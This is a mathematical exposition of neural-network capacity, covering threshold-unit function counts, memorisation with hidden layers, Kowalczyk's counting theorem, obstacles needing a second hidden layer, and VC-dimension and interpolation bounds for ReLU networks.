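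Two further methods apply to deeper networks. Enrichment uses a fixed layer of threshold units to rearrange the corners of the cube so that the next layer can separate them in nearly the maximum number of ways. Stacking combines small networks that compute independently without exceeding the width of any layer.

The general lower limit requires layers of about 150 units or more in networks like these, so it covers neither row of the table. Multiplexing still gives a lower limit for the first row. If the estimate for single units is accurate at 93 inputs, each hidden unit has about 8,170 bits of choice, and the network can compute at least 2^817,000 functions. This is more than the deeper network's upper limit of 2^752,500.

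### Depth, count and regularity

Baldi and Vershynin conclude that, other things being equal, deep networks compute fewer functions than shallow ones. If 1,200 units, including the inputs, are split equally among the layers, the formula gives 128 million bits for 3 layers, 40 million for 6 and 11 million for 12. When the total number of units and the number of inputs are both fixed, and the inputs make up less than half of the total, a single hidden layer with half of the units comes close to the maximum.

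With a fixed number of weights, narrow layers reduce capacity, and depth reduces it only by forcing layers to be narrow. The formula never exceeds n₁ bits per weight, and any network whose hidden layers are all at least as wide as the input comes within a constant factor of this, whatever its depth. A 100-100-100-1 network has 20,100 weights and a limit of 2.01 million bits, or 100 bits per weight, the same as a 100-100-1 network.

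They also suggest that although deep networks can compute fewer functions, those functions are "more regular" and more interesting, which would partly explain why deep networks tend not to overfit. A narrow layer does impose one kind of regularity. In the 100-50-50-50-1 network, the first hidden layer maps 2^100 inputs to at most 2^50 patterns, and inputs with the same pattern must get the same output. But the fall in capacity from about 1 million bits to 750,000 is small compared with what it would need to explain. Networks often generalise from fewer examples than they have weights, and both capacities are far above 10,000, roughly the number of weights in this network.

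Counting the functions a network computes also does not show which functions they are. A single unit with three inputs computes 104 functions, but none of them is the XOR of two of its inputs. The XOR network with two inputs computes only 16, including XOR. Showing that deep networks compute more useful functions would require examining the functions themselves.

### Restricted weights and sparse inputs

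Restrictions on the weights can reduce the count drastically or hardly at all. Baldi and Vershynin (2018), in *Neuronal Capacity*, show that if n is even and the n weights and the threshold can each only be 1 or −1, the unit computes exactly 2^(n+1) functions. For 100 inputs that is 101 bits, compared with 9,476 for unrestricted weights. The proof shows that no two settings give the same function. For any two different settings, there is an input for which the contributions of the weights they share nearly cancel, while those of the weights they differ in all have one sign in the first setting and the opposite sign in the second, so the outputs are opposite. Finding how many random labels such a unit can store needs other methods.

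Requiring positive weights, as in a model of a purely excitatory nerve cell, reduces the count by much less. Flipping the signs of some inputs turns any threshold function into one with positive weights, and there are 2^n ways to choose which inputs to flip. The restriction therefore removes at most n bits, or 100 out of 9,476 when n = 100. Baldi and Vershynin state that, without a threshold, the count is exactly the unrestricted count divided by 2^n. This is false for three inputs, where 4 of the 14 possible functions have positive weights, but 14/8 is 1.75. The division gives only a lower limit, which is enough to support their conclusion that the count remains about n² bits.

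Replacing the threshold unit with a ReLU followed by a threshold adds no bits, although they estimate that it adds n − 1. For a positive threshold t, the ReLU's output exceeds t exactly when its weighted sum does, so the combination computes the same functions as a threshold unit.

A more flexible boundary gives more bits, in proportion to its number of weights. Baldi and Vershynin give about n^(r+1)/r! bits for a polynomial boundary of fixed degree r. For a quadratic boundary with 100 inputs, this is about 500,000 bits from 5,051 weights, again about n bits per weight.

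Sparse activity, where only a few inputs are on at a time, restricts the inputs instead of the weights. For any set S of binary inputs, with |S| members, Baldi and Vershynin's 2019 paper places the number of bits between (log₂|S|)²/16 and

1 + n log₂(e|S|/n), where e ≈ 2.718.

If exactly 5 of 100 inputs are on, there are about 75 million possible inputs, and the upper limit is about 2,100 bits. Sparse activity therefore removes more than three quarters of the unit's choice of functions, measured in bits. The largest set of points the unit can shatter only falls from 101 to 100, because inputs with 5 ones still include 100 linearly independent vectors, which the unit can label in any way.

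## Networks with one hidden layer of threshold units

A single threshold unit with n inputs cannot store every labelling of a set of more than n + 1 points. A network with one hidden layer of threshold units can store any labelling of any finite set of distinct points if the layer is wide enough. However, it cannot realise some simple divisions of the whole plane into two classes, no matter how many hidden units it has.

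### How many hidden units it takes to store N points

The simplest method, which Reed and Marks describe, reduces the problem to points on a line by choosing a direction along which all N points have different positions. Every hidden unit uses this direction as its weight vector, with one threshold in each of the N − 1 gaps between neighbouring points, so the units switch on one at a time along the line. Each unit's output weight is the label just after its gap minus the label just before it. For the labels 0, 1, 1, 0, the weights are 1, 0 and −1, so the output unit's total is 0, 1, 1, 0 at the four points, and a threshold of 0.5 recovers the labels. If the first label is 1, every total is 1 less than its label, and the threshold becomes −0.5. A unit with weight 0 has no effect, so the network needs only one hidden unit per change of label.

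N − 1 hidden units are enough to realise any labelling of N distinct points. Huang and Huang (1991), in *Bounds on the Number of Hidden Neurons in Multilayer Perceptrons*, proved that the same number suffices even when each point has its own real-valued target. Sartori and Antsaklis obtained the same bound that year in *A Simple Method to Derive Bounds on the Size*.

Some sets of N points need all N − 1 hidden units. Huang and Huang's example is N points on a straight line with alternating labels. A hyperplane that does not contain the line crosses it at most once, so each hidden unit changes its output in at most one of the gaps between neighbouring points. The network's output must change in all N − 1 gaps, and it can change only where some hidden unit's output does, so the network needs at least N − 1 hidden units. Adding more hidden layers does not reduce the number needed in the first,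 because later layers receive only the first layer's outputs.

Points in general position are much cheaper to store. Baum (1988), in *On the capabilities of multilayer perceptrons*, showed that about N/n hidden units are enough for N points with n inputs. Bubeck, Eldan and colleagues (2020), in *Network size and weights size for memorization with two-layers neural networks*, write out the construction:

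1. Take the class with fewer points, which has at most N/2 of them, and divide it into groups of n.
2. Put a hyperplane through each group. In general position, n points fix a hyperplane and no other point of the set lies on it.
3. Replace each hyperplane by two parallel hidden units, one with its boundary slightly to one side and the other slightly to the other side. The first output minus the second is 1 inside the thin slab between the boundaries and 0 outside it.
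4. Add up these differences at the output unit. The total is 1 for every point of the smaller class and 0 for every other point, so a threshold of 0.5 separates them. If the smaller class has the label 0, reverse the signs.

For 1,000 points in 10 dimensions, the smaller class has at most 500 points, so at most 50 groups and 100 hidden units are needed. The method based on a line needs up to 999 hidden units. In 100 dimensions, 10 hidden units are enough for the same number of points.

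### Points on a curve and the lower limit

The matching lower limit comes from points on the curve (t, t², …, tⁿ), which for n = 2 is a parabola. Along the curve, a hidden unit's weighted sum is

w₁t + w₂t² + … + wₙtⁿ,

a polynomial of degree n in t. It crosses the unit's threshold at most n times, so the unit changes its output at most n times. For the same reason, no hyperplane contains more than n points of the curve, so any set of points on it is in general position. If N such points have alternating labels, the output has to change N − 1 times, and the network needs at least (N − 1)/n hidden units. For 1,000 points in 10 dimensions that means 100, exactly the number in Baum's construction.

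Baum gives the minimum number of hidden units as N/n, rounded up, which is one too many when N − 1 is a multiple of n. For example, one unit with two inputs can label three points in general position in any way, but 3/2 rounds up to 2. Kowalczyk, citing Baum and a 1992 paper by Sakurai, gives the exact result, that a network with h hidden units can store every labelling of any nh + 1 points in general position. The points on the curve show that nh + 2 is sometimes too many. The network's memorisation capacity is therefore nh + 1 for points in general position, and h + 1 if the points need only be distinct. With h = 1, these equal the capacities of a single unit, n + 1 and 2.

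Partly aligned sets lie between these extremes. Huang and Huang slice such a set into pieces that lie in lower-dimensional subspaces and are in general position there. The more aligned the points are, the lower the dimension of the pieces and the closer the bound comes to N − 1.

### Savings in units and the price in weights

Baum's construction reduces the number of hidden units but not the number of weights. Each of the 100 hidden units has 11 adjustable numbers, so the hidden layer has 1,100 for 1,000 labels. *Some Estimates of Necessary Number of Connections and Hidden Units* (Kowalczyk, 1992) compares this with a network whose hidden units are fixed in advance, so that only the output weights can vary. The output unit is then a single threshold unit with h inputs, which can shatter at most h + 1 points. Realising every labelling of 1,000 points therefore takes 999 fixed hidden units,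 about n times as many as with adjustable hidden units, but about the same number of adjustable weights.

In principle, far fewer weights might be enough. By the function counting theorem, a threshold unit with w weights can label N points in roughly N^w ways, so a network with W weights can label them in at most about N^W ways. Storing every labelling requires 2^N ways, from which Baum derives a lower limit of about N/log₂ N weights, or about 100 for 1,000 points. Baum also suggested that a second hidden layer might reduce the number of units to about √N for suitable points, without reducing the number of weights.

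Another drawback is that the slabs must be thin enough to miss all the other points. Reed and Marks warn that a small change in an input can then change the output completely, so the network may do badly on new inputs.

Bubeck and colleagues adapted the construction to ReLU networks, using 4 × N/n hidden units, rounded up, to fit any real-valued labels. Four ReLUs can produce a function that is zero outside a thin slab and linear inside it, with a slope chosen to match the n labels there. They also calculated the network's total weight, which is the sum over hidden units of the size of the output weight times the length of the vector of input weights and bias. This total gives a tighter bound on generalisation error than the number of units does.

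For N random points on a sphere in n dimensions with random labels, the slab network has a total weight of at least about N²/√n, whereas the smallest possible for any network is about √N. Ignoring constant factors, these are 316,000 and 32 for 1,000 points in 10 dimensions. The same paper gives another construction with a total weight near the minimum and about as many units as Baum's, up to logarithmic factors, but it fits the labels only approximately, and it needs more units as the permitted error shrinks.

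### The number of labellings depends on the points

With hidden units, two sets of N points in general position can have different numbers of realisable dichotomies.

A network with two inputs and two hidden units can realise 62 of the 64 dichotomies of the six corners of a regular hexagon. The two exceptions are the alternating labellings, in which the label changes six times around the hexagon. Each hidden unit's line crosses the outline at most twice, so two lines can account for at most four changes.

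If five points are instead at the corners of a regular pentagon and the sixth is at its centre, the network can realise all 64 dichotomies. When the centre's label differs from that of all five corners, two parallel lines, one on each side of the centre, separate it from them. Some other dichotomies need two lines that each cut off one or two corners. Both sets are in general position, but the network can shatter only the second.

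Before anyone had a counting theorem for such networks, Mitchison and Durbin (1989) showed in *Bounds on the learning capacity of some multi-layer networks* that the Cover capacity of a network with n inputs, h hidden units and s output units, with s ≤ h ≤ n, lies between 2n and nt log t, where t = 1 + h/s. For equal numbers of inputs, hidden units and outputs, Reed and Marks quote the result as between 2n and about 9.3n random patterns. For a single output that is a fixed logical function of the hidden units, the upper limit is of order nh log h. Explicit computations in low dimensions gave capacities above 2n but well below this limit.

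### Kowalczyk's counting theorem

Kowalczyk's 1993 paper showed that the number of dichotomies stays the same when the points move gradually, as long as no n + 1 of them ever lie on one hyperplane. This is because a hyperplane that divides the points into two groups can move along with them, so the possible divisions do not change, and the network's output depends on the points only through the divisions that the hidden units make.

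The arrangements of N points in general position therefore fall into finitely many connected regions, and the count is constant on each. The hexagon and the pentagon with its centre belong to different regions because a point cannot move from a corner to the centre without crossing the line through two others. Kowalczyk also showed that points drawn at random from a continuous distribution have a positive probability of landing in any given region.

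The count has an exact formula for one region, the one that contains the points on the curve (t, t², …, tⁿ), and its derivation is short.

The first label and the gaps where the label changes determine a labelling of N points along the curve, so there are 2 × (N−1 choose k) labellings with k changes. If each of the h hidden units changes its output at most n times along the curve, the network cannot realise a labelling with more than nh changes.

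The network can realise all the other labellings. We can choose the n roots of a polynomial of degree n freely, so a hidden unit can switch in any n gaps. We can therefore assign the first n label changes to the first hidden unit, the next n to the second, and so on.

If n is even, each unit that starts at 0 has returned to 0 before the next one begins to switch. With output weights of 1, the total alternates between 0 and 1 at the required gaps. If n is odd, each unit ends at 1, and output weights that alternate between 1 and −1 produce the same alternation in the total. Reversing all the signs gives the labellings that begin with the other label.

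The number of dichotomies is therefore

2 × [(N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose nh)],

which is C(N, nh + 1) in the notation of the function counting theorem. On these points, the network has exactly as many labellings as a single threshold unit with nh inputs. For two inputs, two hidden units and six points, C(6, 5) = 62, the number for the hexagon.

The network reaches this count only if every input connects to every hidden unit. It can realise a labelling with the full nh changes only if each hidden unit switches in n gaps. The unit's polynomial, of degree n, then has n positive roots, so none of its coefficients is zero. Deleting a connection sets one coefficient to zero, so the network can no longer realise some labellings.

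The coin-toss argument for a single unit also applies here, so exactly half of all dichotomies are realisable at N = 2(nh + 1). Kowalczyk concludes that the Cover capacity lies between nh + 1, where every labelling is still possible, and 2(nh + 1). A network with 10 inputs and 20 hidden units has a capacity between 201 and 402 points, compared with 22 for a single unit with 10 inputs. It has 241 adjustable numbers, 220 in the hidden layer and 21 in the output unit, so its capacity is between 0.8 and 1.7 points per adjustable number. The journal version, *Estimates of storage capacity of multilayer perceptron with thresholdlogic hidden units* (Kowalczyk, 1997), gives a range of 1 to 2 patterns per connection for the most efficient networks, which large networks approach.

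The upper limit of 402 depends on Kowalczyk's strict definition of Cover capacity, which requires the network to realise half of all dichotomies for almost every set of random points. A network fails this requirement if it falls short in any region of positive probability, however small that probability is. Typical random points may allow many more labellings, and physicists' calculations for such points give capacities per weight that grow with the number of hidden units. Mitchison and Durbin's upper limit of order nh log h therefore does not conflict with Kowalczyk's.

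Kowalczyk suspected that the region around the curve has the fewest realisable labellings, but left the question open. If he was right, the capacity under the strict definition is exactly 2(nh + 1). The hexagon is consistent with this guess, since it has two fewer realisable labellings than the pentagon with its centre. The VC dimension is also consistent with it, since for large networks it exceeds 2(nh + 1) by a factor of roughly log₂ h.

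### Four quadrants that no hidden layer can label

Storage concerns only a network's outputs on a finite list of points. When its outputs at other real-valued inputs also matter, one hidden layer is no longer enough for every task.

The standard example extends XOR from the corners of a square to the whole plane. A point has the label 1 if its two coordinates have the same sign, as in the upper right and lower left quadrants, and 0 if they have opposite signs.

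Suppose a network with one hidden layer computes this labelling. Let S(x) be the weighted sum that its output unit compares with a threshold θ. Choose a point P very close to the origin that is not on any hidden unit's boundary, and compare S(P) with S(−P).

- A hidden unit whose boundary misses the origin gives the same output at P and at −P, and indeed at every point close enough to the origin.
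- A hidden unit whose boundary passes through the origin outputs 1 at exactly one of P and −P, so it contributes its output weight exactly once to the sum of S(P) and S(−P).

In either case the contribution does not depend on P, so S(P) + S(−P) equals the same number K for all such points near the origin.

If P is in the upper right quadrant, −P is in the lower left, and both have the label 1. Both values of S therefore exceed θ, so their sum K is greater than 2θ. If P is in the upper left quadrant, both P and −P have the label 0, so K ≤ 2θ. K cannot satisfy both conditions. This argument holds for any number of hidden units and weights of any size, so a wider layer does not help.

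A network with a second hidden layer solves the problem with four hidden units in total. The two units in the first layer each detect whether one coordinate is positive. In the second layer, one unit responds when both coordinates are positive and the other when neither is, and the output unit computes the OR of these two.

One hidden layer can still store any finite sample from the four quadrants. A sample of 1,001 points needs at most 1,000 hidden units, or 500 if the points are in general position. The network labels every sampled point correctly but always mislabels some other points near the origin. Zwietering, Aarts and Wessels (1992), in *Exact Classification With Two-Layered Perceptrons*, studied how fast the required number of hidden units grows as the mislabelled area ε shrinks. They approximated two shapes in the plane that one hidden layer cannot produce exactly, using a number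 of hidden units that grows like log(1/ε) for one shape and 1/ε for the other.

### Which divisions need a second hidden layer

Every dichotomy that a threshold network can compute is polyhedral: a finite number of hyperplanes cut the space into regions, and each region has one label. Two hidden layers are enough to compute any such dichotomy. Each unit in the first layer represents one hyperplane, each unit in the second layer detects one region labelled 1, and the output unit computes the OR of the second layer.

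*Neural networks with linear threshold activations* (Khalife, Cheng and Basu, 2021) proved the corresponding result for networks that output a weighted sum with no final threshold. Two hidden layers can produce any function that is constant on each of finitely many flat-sided pieces. For p pieces, ignoring their boundaries, p(p + 1)/2 + 1 hidden units are enough, or 56 for ten pieces. One hidden layer is enough for functions of one input, but some functions of two or more inputs need two.

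A network with one hidden layer can give the label 1 to a region that is not convex, although Lippmann's 1987 introduction to neural networks stated otherwise. For example, eight hidden units are enough for a square frame, which is a large square with a smaller square hole. Four of the units correspond to the sides of the large square, and the other four to the sides of the hole. Each unit outputs 1 for points on the inner side of its line and 0 for the rest. The output weights are 4 for the first four units and −1 for the others. A point in the frame is inside all four outer sides and at most three inner ones, so its total is at least 16 − 3 = 13. A point in the hole gets 16 − 4 = 12, and a point outside the large square gets at most 12, so a threshold of 12.5 separates the classes. Zwietering and colleagues generalise this to any shape built by taking a convex polyhedron, removing a second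 one, putting back part of what was removed, and so on.

Some polyhedral dichotomies need a second hidden layer. In *Multilayer neural networks* (1996), Brightwell, Kenyon and Paugam-Moisy collected three known obstacles to realising a dichotomy with one hidden layer and added a fourth.

The first, the XOR-situation, occurs when crossing the same boundary hyperplane from left to right changes the label from 0 to 1 at one place and from 1 to 0 at another. Only the hidden units with exactly this boundary change their output at the crossing, so S changes by the same amount at both places, but it would have to rise at the first and fall at the second. The four quadrants are an example, since crossing the vertical axis has opposite effects on the label above and below the origin.

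The second, the XOR-bow-tie, occurs around a point where several boundaries meet. Two opposite regions are both labelled 1 and two other opposite regions are both labelled 0, so the argument with P and −P rules out a single hidden layer. An XOR-bow-tie can occur without any XOR-situation. For example, four lines through one point can cut the plane into eight equal slices, labelled 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1 in order. Each line separates the two labels on only one side of the centre, so no line imposes contradictory conditions. But the first and fifth slices are opposite and both labelled 1, while the third and seventh are opposite and both labelled 0.

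The third obstacle, the XOR-at-infinity, is the same conflict among unbounded regions. From far enough away, lines that are not parallel all seem to pass through one point.

The fourth, the critical cycle, is new in the paper. The conflict forms a loop through three or more crossing points. Suitable output weights exist for each crossing point, but no single choice works for all of them.

The proofs all use equal numbers of small regions from the two classes, chosen so that every possible hidden unit outputs 1 on as many regions from one class as from the other. S then has the same total over both collections. But if a network realised the labelling, S would exceed θ on every region labelled 1 and on none labelled 0, so the totals would differ. Therefore no such network exists.

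Fewer results show when one hidden layer is enough. Gibson proved in 1996 that it is enough for a polyhedral dichotomy on a bounded part of the plane if the dichotomy has no XOR-situation and no three of its boundary lines meet at a point. The proof does not show how to build the network. Brightwell and colleagues treated the two cases that Gibson's conditions exclude. Close to a crossing point in the plane, one hidden layer is enough exactly when there is no bow-tie there, and far from all crossing points it is enough exactly when there is no XOR-at-infinity. They conjectured that the four obstacles are the only ones in the plane.

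They did not offer even a conjecture for three or more dimensions, because new conflicts appear where boundaries intersect in lines or other lower-dimensional sets. It is also not enough to examine the hyperplanes that bound the regions, since adding hidden units whose hyperplanes don't bound any region can sometimes remove the need for a second hidden layer.

Determining which labellings one hidden layer can compute is harder for real-valued inputs because there are infinitely many points to label. With n binary inputs there are only 2ⁿ points, and one hidden layer of 2ⁿ − 1 units can compute every function of them. *Multilayer neural networks and polyhedral dichotomies* (Kenyon and Paugam-Moisy, 1998) describes the real-valued problem as far more intricate than computing Boolean functions.

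## Labelling one favourable set of points versus labelling every set

The network with two inputs and two hidden threshold units can shatter some sets of six points in general position but not others, so its VC dimension is at least 6 while its memorisation capacity is 5. Yun and colleagues attribute such gaps to the definitions, since VC dimension requires a network to shatter only some set of a given size, while memorisation capacity requires it to shatter every set. The gap may be only a point or two in this small network, but in a deep ReLU network with a few thousand weights the VC dimension can be 25 or more times the memorisation capacity.

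### Multiplying the counts of the units

The counting argument behind Baum's lower limit on the number of weights also gives an upper limit on the VC dimension of a threshold network of any depth. A unit with w adjustable numbers can label N points in at most N^w ways. Once the first layer has labelled the points, each point reaches the second layer as a fixed list of 0s and 1s, so the same limit applies to every unit in the second and later layers. Multiplying the limits for all the units adds their exponents, so a network with W adjustable numbers can produce at most N^W labellings.

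Shattering the points takes 2^N labellings, so N can be at most W log₂ N. The VC dimension is therefore at most a constant times W log W. Cover obtained this limit in 1964. In 1989, Baum and Haussler gave an explicit limit of 2W log₂(eU), where U is the number of units and e ≈ 2.718. The number of layers does not appear in it.

The network with 10 inputs, 20 hidden units and 241 adjustable numbers has a VC dimension of at most 1,923, because the product of its units' dichotomy counts falls below 2^N at N = 1,924. This bound is far above the network's memorisation capacity of 201 and its Cover capacity of at most 402, but the counting argument does not show whether any network has a VC dimension in that gap.

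### Threshold networks that reach the limit

Many researchers expected the true limit to be proportional to W. A single threshold unit's VC dimension equals its number of adjustable parameters, and it was hard to see how a network could exceed the sum of its units' VC dimensions. *Neural Nets with Superlinear VC-Dimension* (Maass, 1994) disproved this by constructing, for every n that is a power of 2, a network with at most 17n² connections that shatters a set of n² log₂ n points.

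The network in this construction has binary inputs in three groups, of sizes n, n and log₂ n. Each point has exactly one 1 in each group, at positions p, q and m. Each pair (p, q) has log₂ n points, whose labels spell out a number from 1 to n in binary. To label all the points, the network has to look up the right number for each of the n² pairs.

The weights that store the labels are whole numbers from 1 to n. Only one input in the second group is on, so a hidden unit's weighted sum includes only the weight that belongs to q. For each candidate number i, two hidden units compare this weight with p. One outputs 1 if p is at least the weight, and the other if p is at most the weight, so both output 1 only for the correct i. The second hidden layer then computes the m-th binary digit of i. This works directly if, for a given q, every p has a different number. Maass covers all other cases by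 combining four such tables with XOR.

Each of these weights therefore holds about log₂ n useful bits, which explains the logarithm in W log W. Maass shows that fully connected networks, with no special wiring, also reach order W log W if they have n inputs, a number of units proportional to n, and at least two hidden layers, with a fixed fraction of the units in the first hidden layer and at least 4 log₂ n units in the second.

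The logarithm grows slowly, however. Maass's network has slightly more than 16n² connections, so it stores more than one label per connection only when n is at least 131,072, which requires about 275 billion connections. The result establishes how the VC dimension grows, but gives little information about networks of ordinary size.

In 1993 Sakurai proved a lower bound on the VC dimension of networks with a single hidden layer. Kowalczyk used this bound to show that the VC dimension of a large network exceeds its Cover capacity by a factor of about log₂ h, where h is the number of hidden units.

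The usual upper bounds on a network's error on new data grow with its VC dimension, and experiments suggested that these bounds were too pessimistic. Kowalczyk hoped that bounds based on Cover capacity might be more realistic if typical sets of points allow far fewer labellings than the most favourable set, but did not derive such a bound.

### ReLU networks and depth

In a threshold network, a layer's weights no longer matter to the next layer once its outputs are fixed. But a ReLU passes on a number that still varies with the weights, so the input to a unit in the fifth layer depends on the weights of all five layers. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) adapts the counting argument to this case.

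Fix which ReLUs are on and which are off for each of the N points. The input to every unit is then a polynomial in the weights, whose degree is at most the number of the unit's layer. A 1968 theorem by Warren limits the number of ways in which a list of polynomials can be positive or negative. For m polynomials of degree k in w variables, with m at least w, the limit is

2 × (2emk/w)^w.

Each layer contributes one such factor to the count of labellings, where w is the number of weights in all layers up to that point. Over L layers, the exponents add up to at most LW instead of W, which gives an upper limit on the VC dimension of order WL log W.

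A weight close to the input appears in the exponent for every later layer, so the upper bound is higher for networks with most of their weights near the input. Bartlett and colleagues build networks of this kind with a VC dimension of order WL log(W/L). This lower bound matches the upper bound up to a constant factor unless the depth is nearly as large as the number of weights.

The VC dimension grows fastest with the number of weights in narrow networks whose depth is proportional to that number. One network in the paper has 503 layers and 6,402 parameters when its two adjustable sizes are 100 and 3,200. It shatters a set of 100 × 3,200 = 320,000 points by storing the labels as binary digits of its weights. By Baum and Haussler's limit, a network of threshold units with 6,402 parameters can shatter at most about 168,000 points. In general, this construction with P parameters shatters some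 set of about P²/128 points. Growth faster than order P² is impossible, because the VC dimension of a ReLU network is at most of order P times the number of units.

Networks whose VC dimension grows as order W² were known before ReLUs became common. Koiran and Sontag's *Neural Networks with Quadratic VC Dimension* combines threshold units with linear units, which output their weighted sum unchanged. Networks made only of linear units have a VC dimension of at most W, and networks made only of threshold units are limited to order W log W, but a mixture of the two reaches order W². One favourable set is the whole numbers from 0 to 9,999, which a mixed network with about 2,700 weights can label in every possible way.

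Koiran and Sontag extended the result to smooth units, including the standard sigmoid, an S-shaped function that many early networks used. The best upper limit they cite for sigmoid networks is of order W⁴, which Karpinski and Macintyre proved in 1995.

### Open regions of sets that the network cannot shatter

Consecutive whole numbers and points with a single 1 in each group of inputs are very regular sets. Sontag (1997), in *Shattering All Sets of K Points in 'General Position' Requires (k-1)/2 Parameters*, showed that a class with a large VC dimension may not shatter every set of that size. For classes of functions with p parameters that satisfy certain conditions, there are sets of 2p + 2 points that the class cannot shatter, even if the points are moved slightly in any direction. The guaranteed storage is therefore at most 2p + 1 points.

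The general position assumption rules out three points on a line, but it does not rule out these sets. Shifting the points slightly still leaves such a set, and points drawn at random from a distribution that covers the whole space have a positive probability of forming one.

Counting degrees of freedom explains the result:

1. Arrange the 2p + 2 points in p + 1 close pairs, and give the two members of each pair opposite labels. The boundary between the network's two classes then has to pass between the members of every pair.
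2. If the network could shatter such sets wherever the pairs lay, and however close together the members were, its boundary could pass arbitrarily close to any p + 1 chosen places.
3. In the plane, p + 1 places have 2p + 2 coordinates. Choosing the p parameters fixes a boundary curve, and each place on that curve then has one coordinate left, its position along the curve. This gives p + (p + 1) = 2p + 1 degrees of freedom, one too few.
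4. The arrangements of places that lie on a common boundary therefore form a thin set, like a surface in three-dimensional space. Some arrangement has a small neighbourhood that the thin set misses. Pairs placed there, with their members close enough together, cannot have opposite labels in all p + 1 cases.

The same count works in any number of dimensions. It depends on the thin set leaving gaps, which is why the theorem needs conditions on the functions. A sine wave whose only parameter is its frequency does not meet them. Two points on a line can both be zeros of one such wave exactly when their ratio is rational, and there are such pairs arbitrarily close to any pair of points. Sontag noted in *Remarks on Interpolation and Recognition Using Neural Nets* that any labelling of almost any list of points can be produced by choosing a suitable frequency. The wave's infinite VC dimension therefore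 does not depend on carefully chosen points. A ReLU network has finitely many linear pieces, so its boundaries cannot fill space in this way.

The ReLU network with 6,402 parameters can shatter one set of 320,000 points, but the theorem gives open regions of sets of 12,806 points that the network cannot shatter. The network might still realise most labellings of such a set, so the theorem does not limit the Cover capacity.

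Some ReLU networks reach the limit of 2p + 1 to within a constant factor. Ordering the points along a line also works with ReLUs, and it lets a network store any N distinct points with a number of parameters proportional to N.

Yun and colleagues show that a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 200 units each can fit any labels on any 10,000 distinct points, but fails for some set of 80,203 points. With 10 inputs, the network has 42,601 parameters, so Sontag's limit is 85,203 points.

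### How close together the points have to be

The pairs in Sontag's argument may have to be extremely close, and the theorem does not give a distance. *Sharp Lower Bounds on Interpolation by Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (Siegel, 2024) gives one. If a ReLU network can shatter every set of N points in the unit ball that are at least δ apart, and δ is smaller than e^(−cN) for a certain constant c, then the network needs at least N/6 parameters.

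The proof again uses pairs with opposite labels, but it counts labellings instead of degrees of freedom. Put T equally spaced points on a line segment of length 1 and divide them into T/2 neighbouring pairs. Choose N/2 pairs, and label the first point in each 1 and the second 0. A network that shatters every set of N of the points must be able to realise this labelling for every choice of pairs.

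One setting of the weights can serve several choices, but only if the network's output switches from 1 to 0 at every chosen pair. A ReLU network of a given size can switch at most some number M of times along the line, so covering all the choices takes at least (T/4M)^(N/2) different labellings of the T points. By Warren's theorem, the network can realise at most (KT)^P labellings, where P is the number of parameters and K depends on the size of the network but not on T. For large T, the first expression exceeds the second unless P is at least roughly N/2. At a spacing of e^(−cN), accounting for M and K reduces this lower bound on P to N/6.

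A thousand random points on an interval of length 1 have a smallest gap of around one millionth, whereas e^(−1,000) is about 10^(−434). Random sampling is therefore unlikely to produce anything close to the sets in Siegel's proof. When the smallest distance shrinks only like a power of N, deep networks with about √N parameters can store every labelling. Siegel left open the exact number of parameters needed for distances in between.

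Irregular spacing also limits how well networks approximate functions. Siegel takes a set of points that a network with P parameters cannot shatter, chooses a labelling that the network cannot realise, and places a narrow spike at each point, up or down according to its label. The network has the wrong sign at one or more spikes, so its error there is at least the height of the spike.

For functions of d inputs whose d-th derivatives have a bounded total size, narrowing a spike without changing its height does not increase that total. N spikes can therefore each have a height of order 1/N, however close together they are. The worst-case error for this class cannot fall faster than 1/P. *Optimal Approximation Rates for Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (Siegel, 2024) shows that the error falls like 1/P² if the d-th derivatives are bounded at every point, but the weights then need more and more digits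 as the network grows.

### Capacities by architecture

In the table, W is the number of adjustable parameters, n is the number of inputs and h is the number of units in a hidden layer (h₁ and h₂ if there are two). For networks with hidden layers, the table gives the largest VC dimension that any network of the given type reaches. Guaranteed storage is the memorisation capacity, either for points in general position or for any distinct points.

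| Architecture | VC dimension | Guaranteed storage | Cover capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold unit | W | W in general position; 2 if only distinct | 2W |
| Threshold units, h in the first hidden layer | order W log W | nh + 1 in general position; h + 1 if only distinct | nh + 1 to 2(nh + 1) |
| ReLU, one hidden layer | order W log W | order nh in general position; order h if only distinct | order nh to order W log W |
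| ReLU, two hidden layers | order W log W | order h₁h₂ if only distinct | order h₁h₂ to order W log W |
| ReLU, L layers | order WL log W | order W for suitable widths; never above 2W + 1 | order W to order WL log W |
| ReLU, narrow, depth proportional to W | order W² | order W; never above 2W + 1 | order W to order W² |

The ranges for the Cover capacity of ReLU networks follow from two general facts. A network that can realise every labelling of a set can certainly realise half of them, so the Cover capacity is at least the guaranteed storage. In the other direction, a lemma that Sauer and Shelah published in 1972 limits the number of labellings of N points for a network with VC dimension D to

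(N choose 0) + (N choose 1) + … + (N choose D).

This sum is half of 2^N when N = 2D + 1 and less than half for any larger N, so the Cover capacity is at most 2D + 1. For narrow deep networks, the two facts place the Cover capacity between order W and order W².

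## Storing N labels with about √N parameters in deep networks

By Sontag's theorem, a ReLU network with W parameters cannot store every set of more than 2W + 1 points, but the sets it fails on may contain points that are extremely close together. When the points are at least a modest distance apart, a deep ReLU network can store any N labels with about √N parameters. By the VC dimension bound, it cannot do this with far fewer.

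### From N parameters to √N

A ReLU network with one hidden layer can fit any labels on N distinct points with 2N + n parameters, where n is the input dimension. All N hidden units share one weight vector, which accounts for the n parameters, and each unit has its own bias and output weight. A second hidden layer cuts the number of units to about √N, as Yun and colleagues showed, but the number of parameters stays proportional to N.

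Park, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Provable Memorization via Deep Neural Networks using Sub-linear Parameters*, gave the first construction with fewer parameters than points. It uses about N^(2/3) parameters, and a network only three units wide is enough if it has about N^(2/3) layers. The points must satisfy a condition on Δ, the largest distance between two points divided by the smallest, but the condition is mild because only the logarithm of Δ adds to the number of parameters.

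The condition on Δ is mild for ImageNet, a collection of about a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, so two different images are at least 1 apart, and log₂ Δ is below 17. Park and colleagues calculate that 0.7 million parameters are enough to store all the labels. This is far more than the 10,000 given by N^(2/3) for a million points, because the bound also includes constants and depends on the image size and the number of classes.

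A network can store N labels with about √N parameters only if its number of layers grows with N. With a fixed number of layers, the VC dimension bound implies that it needs at least about N/log N parameters.

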